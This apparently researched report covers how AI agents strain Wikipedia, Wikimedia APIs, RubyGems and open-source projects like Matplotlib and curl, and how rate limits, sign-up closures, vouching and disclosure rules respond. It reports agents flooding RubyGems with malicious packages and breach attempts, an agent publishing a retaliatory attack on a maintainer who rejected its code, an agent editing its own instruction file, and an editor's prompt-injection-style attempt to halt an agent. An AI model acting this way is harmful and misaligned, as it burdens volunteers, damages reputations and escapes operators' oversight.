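The agent then used its own blog and Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, to complain about its treatment. Particle News' *Wikipedia blocks AI agent as editors enforce new ban on LLM-written text* reports that one complaint was about an editor who had tried to stop it by triggering a refusal built into Anthropic's Claude models. The attempt failed. The tactic resembles defensive prompt injection, since it relied on text the agent would read. Even if it had worked, it would have been a poor substitute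 for a block, because it could stop only agents running on Anthropic's models.

Jacobs called the ban an "overreaction". He also objected to the editors trying to identify the agent's operator. They had a good reason to ask, because Wikipedia's bot rules hold the operator responsible, and a block does little if the same person can open another account. But Wikipedia lets people contribute under pseudonyms, and an operator may reasonably want the same privacy. A stable account and a way to contact its owner would meet most of the editors' needs without requiring the operator to give a legal name.

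It is not clear how much of this the agent did on its own initiative. Jacobs told the news site 404 Media that he "might have suggested" it write about its experience on Wikipedia, and Gizmodo reasonably concluded that the protest was not spontaneous self-expression. According to the online summary, Jacobs admitted directing the agent's activities, but his quoted words concern only the posts after the block. They do not show who chose which articles to edit.

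This uncertainty hardly matters under the bot rules, because an operator needs approval whether they dictate every edit or never look at what the agent is doing. This helps volunteers, who would otherwise have to reconstruct the operator's private conversations with the agent before deciding whether to block it.

On 20 March 2026 the English Wikipedia adopted a separate policy against using large language models, the kind of AI model behind chatbots, to generate or rewrite article text. Particle News lists narrow exceptions for copyediting one's own writing and for translation. Editors had spent much of the previous year dealing with AI-written drafts that ranged from gibberish to plausible prose with invented content, according to Data Phoenix's *Wikipedia bans LLM usage for article rewriting and generation*. *The Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia, and Artificial Intelligence* reports that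 an earlier proposal had ended in deadlock and survived only as an essay.

Somebody who pastes a chatbot's paragraph into an article by hand breaks only the text policy, while an agent that repairs dead links without approval breaks only the bot rules.

The bot rules are also easier to enforce than the text policy, because an account that edits every few seconds all night leaves a record that any editor can check. To enforce the text policy, editors often have to judge from the prose alone whether a model wrote it, and they may wrongly accuse someone who writes in a similar style. The Wikimedia Foundation said that Wikipedia's community was still working out how to detect violations and enforce the limits.

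Jacobs could have applied for approval, as bot operators normally do. But the new policy leaves an approved agent much less to do. It could still repair links, fix formatting or flag unsourced sentences, but people must write the articles, apart from the narrow exceptions.

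## Can rate limits protect open APIs and registries?

Wikipedia requires approval for bots that edit but not for programs that only read, though reading in bulk can still do harm. Muncaster (2026), in *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms*, reports that agents the Wikimedia Foundation attributes to OpenAI made millions of requests to the foundation's public APIs, crawled millions of pages, and sent hundreds of thousands of queries to the Wikidata Query Service, which answers questions from a free database of facts. A rate limit works well against one busy client, but much less well against many clients that each stay within it.

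### How a token bucket works

Many services enforce rate limits with a token bucket, a running count of the requests a client may still make. The bucket refills at a fixed rate up to a set maximum, and each request uses one token. A client with no tokens left gets an error, usually HTTP 429 ("Too Many Requests"), and has to wait for the next token.

If each request uses one token from a bucket that holds 10 and refills at one a second, a client that has been idle can make 10 requests at once, for example to load a page with ten images, and then one a second. Over an hour it can make at most 10 + 3,600 = 3,610 requests. Staying idle longer doesn't allow a bigger burst, because the bucket never holds more than 10 tokens. The document-processing company Parseur has a similar rule, with 5 requests a second and an initial burst of 20, which allows 18,020 requests in the first hour.

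A rate limit is enough when a single client causes the trouble. Van der Waa's *Rate limit mediawiki API endpoint*, a change to the servers of the free operating system Arch Linux, describes one user who sent about 20 requests a second to the project's wiki and kept its processor fully occupied. A simple rate limit solved the problem.

Now suppose 1,200 agents use the service, each with its own key, a code that identifies an account to an API. If every agent obeys the limit of 3,610 requests an hour, together they can still make 4,332,000 an hour, or about 1,200 a second. If they all start with full buckets, 12,000 requests can arrive at once. The owner could cut each allowance to a thousandth, but then a person could make fewer than four requests an hour.

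The owner could instead add a second bucket that all clients share. This would keep the server running, but agents could still crowd out the people who use it. If the shared bucket refills at 100 tokens a second and the agents send 1,200 requests a second, only about one request in twelve succeeds, and a person's single request is as likely to fail as any request from an agent.

### Addresses, accounts and operators

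How much a rate limit achieves depends on what the owner counts as one client. Here are three ways to apply the same limit to one operator's 1,200 agents.

| Who gets a bucket | Most requests the agents can make in an hour | Honest users who may suffer |
|---|---|---|
| Each key, with one key per agent | 4,332,000 | People whose tools don't log in |
| Each internet address, with the agents spread over 40 | 144,400 | People who share an address |
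| Each operator | 3,610 | Customers of an operator that serves many people |

**Addresses** are convenient to limit because every request comes from one and nobody has to register. But a university may put 3,000 people behind a single address, which would leave them barely one request an hour each. Large scrapers, which are programs that copy websites in bulk, can spread their requests over many addresses. In *Too many requests* (gnuzoo, 2025), a user of the website for the wiki program PmWiki asked why it kept telling them to slow down. Someone replied that scrapers had been coming from thousands of addresses, so when the server was busy, it allowed each address no more than 10 requests in 20 seconds. At that rate, 5,000 addresses could still send 2,500 requests a second, while a person who quickly opened a dozen pages at a busy time would get an error.

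Owners under pressure sometimes rate-limit a whole country as if it were one source. Wellcome Collection (2026), the incident log of a London museum and library, records a morning in February when the institution's website became slow. Staff first suspected a faulty release of their own software, then noticed a spike of requests from Vietnam. They temporarily extended a rate-limiting rule to the whole country, including any ordinary readers there.

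Accounts give an API's owner something more stable to count. At the start of 2026, about a third of requests to Wikimedia's APIs came from clients that had not identified themselves. In *New global API rate limits* (2026), Tweed, a product manager at the Wikimedia Foundation, announced limits meant to reduce that share, with larger allowances for those who log in. MediaWiki's *Wikimedia APIs/Rate limits* listed the limits while the foundation was introducing them that spring.

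| Client | Requests per hour |
|---|---|
| Program known only by its internet address | 500 |
| Web browser whose user is not logged in | 1,000 |
| Program logged in to an account | 10,000 |
| Bot that a wiki's community has approved | "very high" |

The foundation was still adjusting its rate limits. By late April it allowed browsers 200 requests a minute, or 12,000 an hour (Arias Mallo, 2026, *Wikipedia returning 429 for some images*).

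This arrangement keeps the APIs open to strangers but gives them a good reason to identify themselves, since logging in multiplies a program's allowance by twenty. It does not limit how many accounts one operator can hold, so it is still vulnerable to a Sybil attack.

The limits also affected some of Wikimedia's most active volunteers. One had been making more than 100,000 edits a month to image descriptions, and two of the tools this volunteer relied on stopped working almost entirely. Spread over 30 eight-hour days, that is about 417 edits an hour, which would exceed 1,000 requests an hour if each edit takes three requests. Kinzler (2026), an engineer at the foundation, answered that the tools should work if their users logged in. Kinzler explained that the foundation did not want to break community tools but "can't distinguish them from commercial scrapers". Logging in is a small burden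 for a volunteer, but the tools' developers first have to add support for it.

A shared tool can look like one busy client even if each of its users makes few requests. OpenRefine's *Wikidata reconciliation service changes / Wikimedia rate limits* describes this happening to a service that matches names in people's spreadsheets to entries in Wikidata. The service's operators moved the traffic to Wikimedia's own hosting, which is exempt from the limits. That solved the immediate problem, but only because the Wikimedia Foundation offers such hosting to community projects.

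Programs can also identify themselves with a User-Agent, a short label attached to each request. The label is easy to fake. *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*, a presentation by Petrillo and Müller, points out that anyone can pretend to be "AIbot". An honest label does not guarantee access either. The company Geneea reported on Wikimedia Phabricator, the foundation's bug tracker, that its program for keeping a copy of Wikidata up to date was blocked even though its label followed the policy.

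Keys are harder to fake than labels, but people can share or lose them. One researcher told Fortune (2026) that almost anyone could obtain the keys agents had used to request official statistics, and that some people "did not guard them well". At least one user's key ended up in a public log. An agent with somebody else's key uses up that person's tokens, and the service may block the wrong person.

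**Operators** are the most sensible group to limit, because they can't get a larger allowance by starting more agents. The Wikimedia Foundation defines an operator as anyone who deploys software that causes calls to its APIs, and forbids operators to circumvent limits. The definition covers someone who writes a small tool for others to run, because that person's code determines how often the tool sends requests. By the same reasoning, a company that supplies personal agents would be an operator even when its customers choose the tasks.

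Such a company may need a much larger allowance than other operators. If a million people use its agents, a limit of 3,610 requests an hour lets fewer than four in a thousand of them look something up each hour. An allowance that grows with the number of customers is fairer, but it gives the company a reason to exaggerate that number. Petrillo and Müller add that big companies don't always know how much traffic they generate, and that several teams may collect the same data. A single limit for the whole company would encourage those teams to share one copy. To enforce it, the service has to know which agents belong to the company, perhaps from a signature attached to each request.

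### Charging for the cost of a request

A token bucket normally counts every request the same, although some take far more computing than others. Wikimedia keeps copies of popular pages in data centres close to readers, where sending them takes little computing. A request for a page nobody has opened recently has to travel to a main data centre. People tend to read the same pages, while scrapers work through everything, including pages hardly anybody reads.

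*How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025) reports that bots accounted for about 35 per cent of page views but at least 65 per cent of the most resource-intensive traffic. If the two figures are comparable, a bot's page view generated about three and a half times as much of that traffic as a person's. The bandwidth used to download images, videos and other media had grown by 50 per cent since January 2024, mostly because of scrapers.

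That growth left less spare capacity for busy days. When former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, his English Wikipedia article received more than 2.8 million views in a day, which the servers could handle. But many people also played a 90-minute video of a 1980 presidential debate, and network traffic doubled. For about an hour, some of Wikimedia's connections were full and pages loaded slowly for some users. Readers caused the surge, but Mueller and colleagues argue that Wikimedia would have had room for it without the scrapers.

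An owner can deduct more tokens for requests that use more resources. Crossref, which keeps records of scholarly publications, lets most users look up five single records a second but make only one request a second for a list of records. This has the same effect as deducting one token for a record and five for a list. According to Crossref's *Refining REST API limits for improved stability and reliability*, the new limits were aimed at a few users who made large numbers of complex requests from several addresses. In a plan on Wikimedia Phabricator for their own limiter, Wikimedia's engineers similarly do not count requests answered from stored copies, because these use few resources.

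The drawback is that clients can't easily predict how much of their limit a request will use. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Nakavo* describes the confusion of a two-person company building a trip-planning app. The pair believed they could make 5,000 requests an hour, but got errors after about 150 in total. Their program sometimes requested full-size original images when a standard smaller copy would have done, and the errors stopped once they changed this. The error message had included advice to use the standard sizes, which an agent might have followed without asking anyone.

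A data limit can also penalise people for where they live. In *Bandwidth limit has become trivial to hit*, stillhart (2026) complains of reaching the limit on OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers edit, when working on Zürich. A dense city has more buildings and streets to load, so a new mapper there may hit the limit before making an edit.

Some heavy users would put less load on the servers if they could download everything in one file. In a comment on a reprint of the article by Mueller and colleagues, the Wikipedia volunteer HaeB pointed out that Wikimedia offered such files for its text but had offered none for its media collection for more than a decade. Wikimedia's revised rules asked people downloading media to stay below 25 megabits a second. At that speed, copying the 144 million files then in the collection would take about four years and five months if they average 3 megabytes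 each. HaeB saw this as a threat to the right to copy a whole wiki and run it elsewhere.

Mueller replied that bulk files might help researchers and developers but would not stop companies from scraping. Companies prefer one tool that works on every website, and they were already scraping material that Wikimedia offered in bulk. The reply is persuasive about scrapers, but HaeB's point still matters for honest users, who can use bulk files only if they exist. In June 2026 the foundation raised the free allowance on its service for heavy users from 5,000 to 50,000 requests a month, according to Wikimedia's *Tech News 2026* (2026). The new allowance averages about 70 requests an hour, which is enough for a small project but not for copying the collection.

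### When programs try again

Programs usually retry failed requests, because many faults last only a moment. This helps when one program does it, but thousands of programs retrying can prolong a short fault.

Suppose a service can answer 100 requests a second and normally receives 90. If a brief fault leaves them all unanswered and every program retries up to three times, the load can rise to 360 a second. Once the fault ends, the service can still answer only 100. If it handles requests in order, many answers arrive after the sender has given up and retried. The service then uses capacity on answers that are no longer needed, and it can stay overloaded after the fault is gone.

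Retries also multiply when several pieces of software handle the same request. If an agent, the software library it uses, and a relay between the library and the service each try four times, a single request can become 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 requests.

The standard remedy is exponential back-off, in which a client doubles its wait after every failure, for example from 5 seconds to 10, 20 and 40. Clients also need to wait for different lengths of time. If a service refuses 1,200 agents at the same moment and each waits exactly five seconds, all 1,200 come back together. If each adds a random delay of up to a minute, about 20 return every second. Random delays matter especially for copies of one model, which tend to make the same choice at the same time.

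Wikimedia's servers usually include a wait time when they refuse a request. If they don't, MediaWiki advises clients to wait at least five seconds or back off exponentially. The Wikimedia Foundation asks crawlers of some of its other services to stop for at least 15 minutes after a server error. These rules depend on the client's cooperation, and an agent with a deadline has a reason to try again sooner.

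Cooperation can even put a client at a disadvantage. Well-behaved bots on Wikidata set their requests to be refused whenever the system's updates fall too far behind. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Pywikibot reports maxlag retry error* reports that after 25 March 2026 the delay stayed above six seconds for days, and bots that followed this convention failed every time. A scraper that ignored it could carry on. The convention works for short peaks, but under constant load it mainly stops the clients that were already careful.

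Repeating a request can also carry out an action twice. Suppose an agent books a hotel room and the hotel's system records the booking, but the confirmation gets lost. The agent can't tell this apart from a failed booking, so it tries again and its user pays for two rooms. Asking twice for tomorrow's weather does no such harm, so the problem mostly concerns requests that write data or claim a resource.

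To prevent a duplicate booking, the agent attaches a unique reference to the booking and uses the same reference for every retry. The hotel's system stores the reference with the booking, and if the reference arrives again, it returns the first confirmation instead of making a new booking. The reference has to stay the same for the whole task. If an agent crashes, starts again from its user's instructions and creates a new reference, the hotel's system treats the retry as a new request. Two agents working for the same family could cause the same problem, and the hotel might reasonably assume that the family wanted two rooms.

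### The Wikidata outage of May 2026

A partial failure of the Wikidata Query Service shows how rate limits work under pressure. It began on the afternoon of 7 May 2026 and lasted just under four days. At the worst point, half of all outside requests timed out, and six servers gave answers from data more than 20 hours old. Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026) relays these figures from Wikimedia's incident report.

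*Investigate rdf-streaming-updater consumer failures in eqiad* (2026), the engineers' own account on Wikimedia Phabricator, explains how a limit meant to protect the service spread the problem to Wikidata. Scrapers overloaded the database behind the service, which then began to limit its clients. One of those clients was Wikimedia's own program for keeping the database up to date. The token bucket applied the same limit to it as to any other busy client and refused its updates, so the data grew older. Once the delay was long enough, a safeguard on Wikidata itself began to slow down requests there too.

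On Friday 8 May the engineers imposed strict limits on the heaviest users they could find, but the failures continued through the weekend. They had identified these users from a sample of one in every 128 requests to all Wikimedia sites. On Monday they read the query service's complete logs and found a scraper they had not spotted in the sample. After they restricted it, the rate of timeouts returned to normal.

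A sample of traffic could hide a damaging client. Petrillo and Müller put Wikimedia's traffic at about 25 billion page views a month, so an hour's sample contains roughly 270,000 views. A scraper that sends 1,000 very slow queries in that hour would add about eight entries to the sample. Measuring the computing time each client used would have been a better guide than counting its requests.

The engineers have since worked out how to exempt the update program from the limit and planned better tools for monitoring traffic in real time. One also suggested moving the rate limits to the gateway that handles Wikimedia's other APIs. Novaknown reports that the emergency limits affected some legitimate users and that Wikimedia later lifted the limits. During an earlier overload in January, a hasty block shut out someone whose program made only two requests an hour.

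The Wikimedia Foundation says that traffic from agents it believes OpenAI operated "may have contributed" to the outage. The evidence does not support a stronger claim, because the incident report attributes the outage to "aggressive web scrapers" without naming OpenAI, and the foundation has not said whether OpenAI's agents were the scraper that the engineers missed. The service was also already fragile, since it relied on database software that its makers had abandoned in 2018. During an earlier overload, described in Wikimedia Phabricator's *WDQS high load/lag incident 2025-11-10* (2025), engineers at first found no obviously abusive traffic with their usual tools.

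The outage is therefore good evidence of how limits fail when engineers can't see who is causing the load, but weak evidence of how much damage AI agents did. It made no difference to the people whose queries timed out whether the requests came from an agent or an ordinary scraper, but it matters a great deal to Wikimedia, which can ask an operator to stop if it can identify them.

### How RubyGems closed its sign-ups

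RubyGems is a public library of software packages for the programming language Ruby. Anyone can open an account and publish a package for other programmers to install. A flood of packages is harder to deal with than a flood of read requests, because each accepted package stays in the library until somebody removes it.

*OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed cyber-attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026) traces the agents' first package to 5 May. The agents submitted more than 2,000 packages on 11 and 12 May. RubyGems stopped accepting new users on 12 May, reported the next day that the spam had ended, and removed over 500 malicious packages. It reopened sign-ups on 16 May.

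The agents had created many accounts, so a limit on each account would have had little effect. Even with a strict limit of ten packages a day per account, 100 accounts could publish 2,000 in two days. Closing sign-ups worked better because it stopped the agents from creating more accounts. Existing users could keep their accounts, but programmers who wanted to join that week had to wait. This is sensible in an emergency, but a library that depends on new contributors can't stay closed to them for long. The agents also came back after sign-ups reopened, with 5 packages in late May and another 83 on 18 June.

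Many of the packages fetched already public information from British local government websites, which puzzled the security companies that first examined them. Some also tried to breach RubyGems and a related site. A member of the RubyGems security team called the incident a "major malicious attack".

Kitts and colleagues attribute the packages to agents run inside OpenAI. Hundreds had "oai" in their names, and fifteen gave "oai" as their author. An AI-text detector classified the packages it checked as entirely AI-generated. The agents' tasks also closely resembled those of the agents on DSEWiki, the German programming wiki. The first known test edits to public wikis were made on 11 May, the day of the flood.

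Each piece of evidence has a weakness. Anybody can put "oai" in a name, and a text detector can suggest that an AI model wrote something but can't identify who ran the model. The similarity of the tasks is more convincing, especially because OpenAI has confirmed that the agents on DSEWiki were its own. Together the evidence makes a strong case. But the researchers worked from public packages and conversations with the two sites, without OpenAI's records of the agents' reasoning, so they don't know why the agents chose RubyGems or whether the attempted breach succeeded.

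According to Novaknown, Wikimedia also drew on this research when it attributed activity on its own sites to OpenAI. The two attributions therefore support each other less than two fully independent investigations would.

### Libraries, archives and computational challenges

Smaller institutions have had similar trouble with crawlers, programs that follow links and copy the pages they find. Most crawlers repeat one fixed task, so they are not AI agents, but they show what happens when there are many more automated readers.

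In April 2025 the Confederation of Open Access Repositories, whose members keep free collections of research, surveyed its community and found that more than 90 per cent of the 66 respondents had encountered aggressive bots, usually more than once a week. Michael Weinberg's report *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline?*, published that June by the GLAM-E Lab, surveyed museums, libraries and archives. Of 43 respondents, 39 had seen a recent increase in traffic, and 27 of those blamed bots collecting training data for AI.

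People with a bot problem are more likely to answer a survey about bots, so these shares probably overstate how common the problem is. Respondents also had to guess what the bots were for, because many crawlers disguise themselves. Still, the surveys show that the problem extends well beyond famous sites like Wikipedia.

The software platform museum-digital views scrapers more positively. museum-digital (2025) describes them as a free stress test because they find slow pages that its programmers have not yet improved. Timelines, image processing and PDF creation remained hard to speed up. This attitude is reasonable for a platform with enough programmers to work on such problems, but a small archive that relies on somebody else's software may be unable to fix the slow pages that scrapers reveal.

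Many websites have turned to a computational challenge instead. The best known is Anubis, which the programmer Xe Iaso released in January 2025 after Amazon's crawler overloaded one of Iaso's servers. Anubis makes a browser solve a puzzle on its first visit, similar to the one Hashcash requires a sender's computer to solve before sending an email. The browser then stores a cookie that lets it skip the puzzle until the cookie expires. Anubis blocks simple crawlers that cannot run the puzzle's code, and crawlers that discard their cookies must solve a new puzzle on every visit.

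In March 2025 Bart Piotrowski, a system administrator for the free software project GNOME, reported that its servers had received about 81,000 requests in two and a half hours and that only 3 per cent had passed the challenge. Piotrowski took this as a hint that the other 97 per cent came from bots, though some may have come from people who gave up or whose browsers could not run the code. The challenge removed most of the load, but the figure doesn't measure how many readers it turned away.

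How long readers wait depends on their device. Ars Technica reported that month that some people on phones had waited up to two minutes. Readers who switch off JavaScript, the language the puzzle runs in, may not get in.

A determined crawler needs very little computing time to solve these puzzles. In August 2025, the security researcher Tavis Ormandy calculated that a typical puzzle took about 65,000 attempts. An ordinary rented server could make about 2 million attempts a second, so each pass needed roughly a thirtieth of a second. Ormandy counted some 11,500 websites that used Anubis, and obtaining a pass for every one would take about six minutes. Laurie and Clayton's objection to requiring computation for sending email applies here too, since a puzzle easy enough for an old phone is trivial for a server.

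Anubis had worked mainly because most crawlers didn't run the puzzle's code, and their owners could change that. In the same month Codeberg, a non-profit website where programmers share code, reported that AI crawlers could now solve the challenges. When an AI agent uses an ordinary web browser, the browser solves the puzzle automatically. The agent then gets the same pass as a person, and the website again has to decide how many requests each visitor may make.

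## What happens when agents submit work that people must check?

Agents could publish packages on RubyGems without anyone approving them, but most open-source projects are stricter about changes to their own code. A stranger can propose a change, usually as a "pull request" on the code-hosting site GitHub, but it has no effect until one of the project's maintainers merges it. This protects the code well, but the maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, still have to read the proposals.

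Tim Hoffmann, who helps maintain the charting library Matplotlib, wrote in a comment quoted by the technology publisher O'Reilly that "Agents change the cost balance between generating and reviewing code". Operators can automate the generating, so more code arrives, but review is "still a manual human activity" that falls to a few core developers. Sending a change can therefore take much less work than dealing with it. The same is true of spam, but most people can recognise spam at a glance. A maintainer may have to run a proposed change and work out what it does before discovering that it is useless. According to IT Brief New Zealand, one person asked GitHub how much time to spend on something its sender had spent no time on.

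By June 2026 agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month, according to GitHub figures in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026). If each took ten minutes to review, that would be full-time work for about 18,000 people. But some of these pull requests go to projects that the agent's operator runs, so no stranger has to review them.

### Matplotlib's rejected proposal

Matplotlib requires a person to be involved in any contribution of new code, to limit the burden on its volunteers. It also sets aside easy tasks, called "good first issues", for people who are learning to contribute. Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, found a way to make part of the library slightly faster and posted it as one of these tasks to give a newcomer some practice. Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that measuring and describing the change took longer than making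 it would have.

An AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted the change instead. It ran on OpenClaw, a program for running personal agents, and nobody at Matplotlib knew who operated it. Shambaugh closed the proposal on 10 February 2026. The agent then looked through his past contributions and published a blog post accusing him of hypocrisy, "gatekeeping" and fear of being replaced. It also posted a link to the attack under the closed proposal (Willison, 2026). It later published an apology but left the attack online.

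About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online took the agent's side, generally where people had linked directly to its blog. Few readers had time to check its accusations. Closing the proposal took little time, but Shambaugh later wrote several long articles about what followed.

404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* quotes the agent's complaint that Matplotlib had not rejected its change for being bad. That was true when Shambaugh closed the proposal. The maintainers later discussed the change and decided that the gain was too fragile and depended too much on the machine, so they would not have merged it from anyone. Reaching that verdict took a discussion among several experts, while one maintainer could apply the rule about agents by looking at the account. The rule saves review capacity because it doesn't consider quality.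 For the same reason, it will sometimes exclude good code, so judging every proposal on its merits from the start might seem fairer.

The operator came forward anonymously about a week later and called the agent a "social experiment" in contributing to scientific software. Shambaugh published the operator's account. The operator had told the agent to find bugs, submit fixes and blog about its work, and otherwise sent it messages of five to ten words. When the agent mentioned comments on its proposals, the operator usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". The file that set the agent's personality included the line "Don't stand down", but the agent could edit this file, and the operator did not know when the line had appeared. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, but left the agent running for six more days without explaining why.

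Shambaugh put the odds at 75 per cent that the agent had acted without instruction or approval, 20 per cent that the operator had directed or approved the attack, and 5 per cent that a person had written it while posing as an agent. The agent had been active for 59 hours without a break and had produced long posts faster than a person could. But the operator could have intervened at any point in that time, and nobody else can verify the operator's version of events. Either way, the operator had set up an agent to publish posts about real people without anyone reading them first. AI Village later adopted a rule that a person must approve each email to a stranger. A similar rule for posts would have given the operator a chance to stop the attack.

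### What happened to curl's bug reports

curl is a program and software library for transferring data over the internet, with perhaps 30 billion installations. From 2019 the project paid rewards for reports of security flaws. Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*, counted 81 genuine problems and more than $90,000 in payments. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, had considered the programme a success.

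The average reward was about $1,100. Anyone who could produce a report for a dollar would therefore profit if one in a thousand was genuine, much as the Storm botnet's owners could stay in business with one sale per 12 million messages. By mid-2025, about a fifth of the reports were what Stenberg called "AI slop", careless text from a language model. Others looked suspicious but were harder to identify.

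curl stopped paying for reports on 1 February 2026. In *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026*, Stenberg wrote that fewer reports were arriving but that some were still slop. Then the reports changed, as Stenberg (2026) describes in *High-Quality Chaos*. From March they came faster than ever, nearly all of them written with AI, and most were of high quality. The table combines these figures with later ones from Stenberg's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026).

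| Period | Reports per week | Share that were real vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 1.6 (calculated from the 2026 rate) | About 15% |
| First half of 2025 | About 2 | About 5% |
| Spring 2026 | More than 7 by May | 15–16% in April |

The reports may have improved because curl ended its rewards, but curl also moved its reporting from the platform HackerOne to GitHub in February and back again in March, and AI models were improving throughout. We can't tell from the figures which of these caused the improvement. Reports kept coming without the money, at about twice the 2025 rate.

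The share of curl's reports that were real vulnerabilities roughly tripled between 2025 and 2026. The total grew so much that the number of reports that were not vulnerabilities also roughly tripled, from about 1.9 to 5.9 a week. Many of those were still useful, since about 43 per cent of 2026's ordinary reports described a bug that was not a security problem. When Stenberg informally asked other projects, people from more than 20 of them, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, reported the same trend.

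### How projects limit submissions

Projects have responded in several ways, which differ in what they ask of a stranger before a person looks at the work.

| Response | What the stranger has to do first |
|---|---|
| Closing outside proposals | Get permission to change the project's code |
| Capping open proposals | Wait for an answer to earlier ones |
| Requiring disclosure | State whether AI helped |
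| Vouching | Persuade a trusted member to vouch |
| Sorting by AI | Pass an automated check |

Since February 2026, GitHub has let any project turn off pull requests or accept them only from collaborators, people who already have permission to change the code (GitHub, *New repository settings for configuring pull request access*, 2026). The second option is an allowlist, which stops unwanted proposals completely but also prevents newcomers from earning trust in the usual way, by proposing something good. In June, GitHub added a similar restriction for issues, where users report bugs and request features, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub Extends Contribution Controls from PRs to Issues* (2026).

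GitHub has a milder option that lets a project cap how many open proposals an outsider may have at once. This hardly affects newcomers, who rarely need more than one. Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* already asks them to finish their first proposal before opening another. But a cap limits the backlog, not the total work, because an agent can submit a new proposal as soon as a maintainer rejects the previous one. An operator with 20 accounts also gets 20 times the allowance.

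curl tried a complete but temporary closure, refusing all vulnerability reports in July 2026 except from customers with paid support contracts. In a post titled *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) recalls only one report arriving by private email, which he ignored. The maintainers rested and caught up on proposals that the security work had pushed aside. Not one company bought a support contract to cover the gap, and Stenberg concluded that commercial users were not worried. They may also not have noticed. The pause clearly helped the people involved, but it probably postponed many reports rather than preventing them, since other security teams Stenberg belonged to saw little let-up that month.

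It could also have delayed the fix for a serious flaw. On 15 September, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported one of curl's worst flaws in a long time, found with the company's AI scanner. curl brought its next release forward by two weeks to fix it. If Tong had found the flaw in early July, the report would have had to wait until August.

**Disclosure** keeps a project open to outside contributors. In its *Guidance for AI-led contributions*, Wagtail, a project that makes software for managing websites, asks people who used AI to say so and to confirm that they have checked the code. Matplotlib's proposal form has a section for the same purpose. Honest contributors need only add a sentence, and reviewers learn what kind of mistakes to look for. But disclosure doesn't reduce the number of proposals, and an agent can add the sentence as easily as a person can. A false statement may still help maintainers,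 because it gives them a reason to ban someone without a long argument about the code.

Some projects go further and restrict how contributors use AI. Matplotlib forbids agents to open issues, submit proposals or post comments. SunPy's *AI Usage*, the policy of a library for solar physics, asks people not to submit anything from a fully automated tool, and adds that AI "must not shift disproportionate effort" onto the project. That second rule addresses the imbalance between the effort of submitting work and the effort of checking it, though maintainers may have to check a submission before they can tell that it breaks the rule.

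Newcomers sometimes face stricter rules than regulars. mypy, a tool that checks Python programs for errors, is neutral about AI in general but discourages new contributors from using it, because the project wants people who will stay and understand its code. In *Proposal to strengthen SciPy AI policy*, members of SciPy, a library for scientific computing, have discussed barring first-time contributors from submitting AI-written code. Like the dues in Friedman and Resnick's model, these rules make newcomers do more than established members. Here, though, the extra work may benefit newcomers, who learn from it.

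**Vouching** means that a trusted person judges contributors before anyone reviews their work. The programmer Mitchell Hashimoto created Vouch, a tool that lets only people on a project's list contribute to the parts of the project it covers. A trusted member can add someone to the list or block them by "denouncing" them. According to a copy of the tool's description on Ecosyste.ms, a software directory, the effort of submitting a change used to be enough of a filter but no longer is. Each project decides who may vouch and on what grounds.

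Assessing a person once takes less work than assessing everything they send, especially if they contribute regularly. Projects can also combine their lists, so that someone trusted in one place doesn't have to start again in another, according to It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem*. But sharing lists spreads mistakes too, because if ten projects accept one another's lists, all ten will trust anyone the most careless one approves. Douceur's warning about vouching also applies, since an operator who gets one account onto a list with voting rights may be able to add others. To see how vouching affects newcomers, a project could compare the number of first-time contributors in the year before adopting it and the year after.

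**Sorting by AI** could add review capacity instead of keeping people out. curl uses two AI tools to comment on proposed changes. Stenberg finds that they regularly catch mistakes, but people still review every change.

In November 2026 Anthropic's scanner sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at the project's request, which gives some evidence of how well AI could sort vulnerability reports. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* gives the maintainers' verdicts: 5 were vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, 3 were not bugs, and 1 was entirely wrong and recommended a change that would have created the flaw it described. So 41 of the 45 reports, or 91 per cent, identified a real problem, but only 11 per cent identified a vulnerability. curl had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability, which explains some of the gap.

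This evidence is indirect because the scanner was looking for flaws, not sorting other people's reports. It suggests AI could already remove much of the nonsense from curl's inbox, but would be much less reliable at deciding which real problems are urgent, which is where maintainers need the most help.

In October curl began to require public reports for all but the most serious flaws, so that anyone could help assess and fix them. Stenberg admitted that this does not reduce the work per report and gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a flaw, but he saw few other ways to avoid being overwhelmed.

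### Would better agents solve the problem?

If poor submissions are the problem, better models should eventually fix it. Studies of pull requests seem to support this, since acceptance rates evidently depend on the choice of agent. OpenAI's Codex had 85.8 per cent of its 20,993 pull requests accepted in *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026), while *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) puts the acceptance rate for GitHub's Copilot at 45 per cent.

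However, high acceptance rates do not necessarily mean that strangers welcome the work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of 1,105 attempts by agents to make software faster, notes that operators sometimes merge their own agent's proposal within minutes and without a review. It is fairer to compare agents with people in the same projects. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises two studies that did this, and both found that maintainers accepted agents' proposals less often than people's. One compared proposals made with Claude Code to others by the same authors.

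The acceptance rate for speed improvements also did not rise steadily as models improved. It stayed between 53 and 69 per cent each month from May 2025. Operators may have been giving their agents harder tasks, which would hide an improvement. But many rejections were deserved, because most of the claimed gains failed to appear when the researchers re-ran the rejected fixes.

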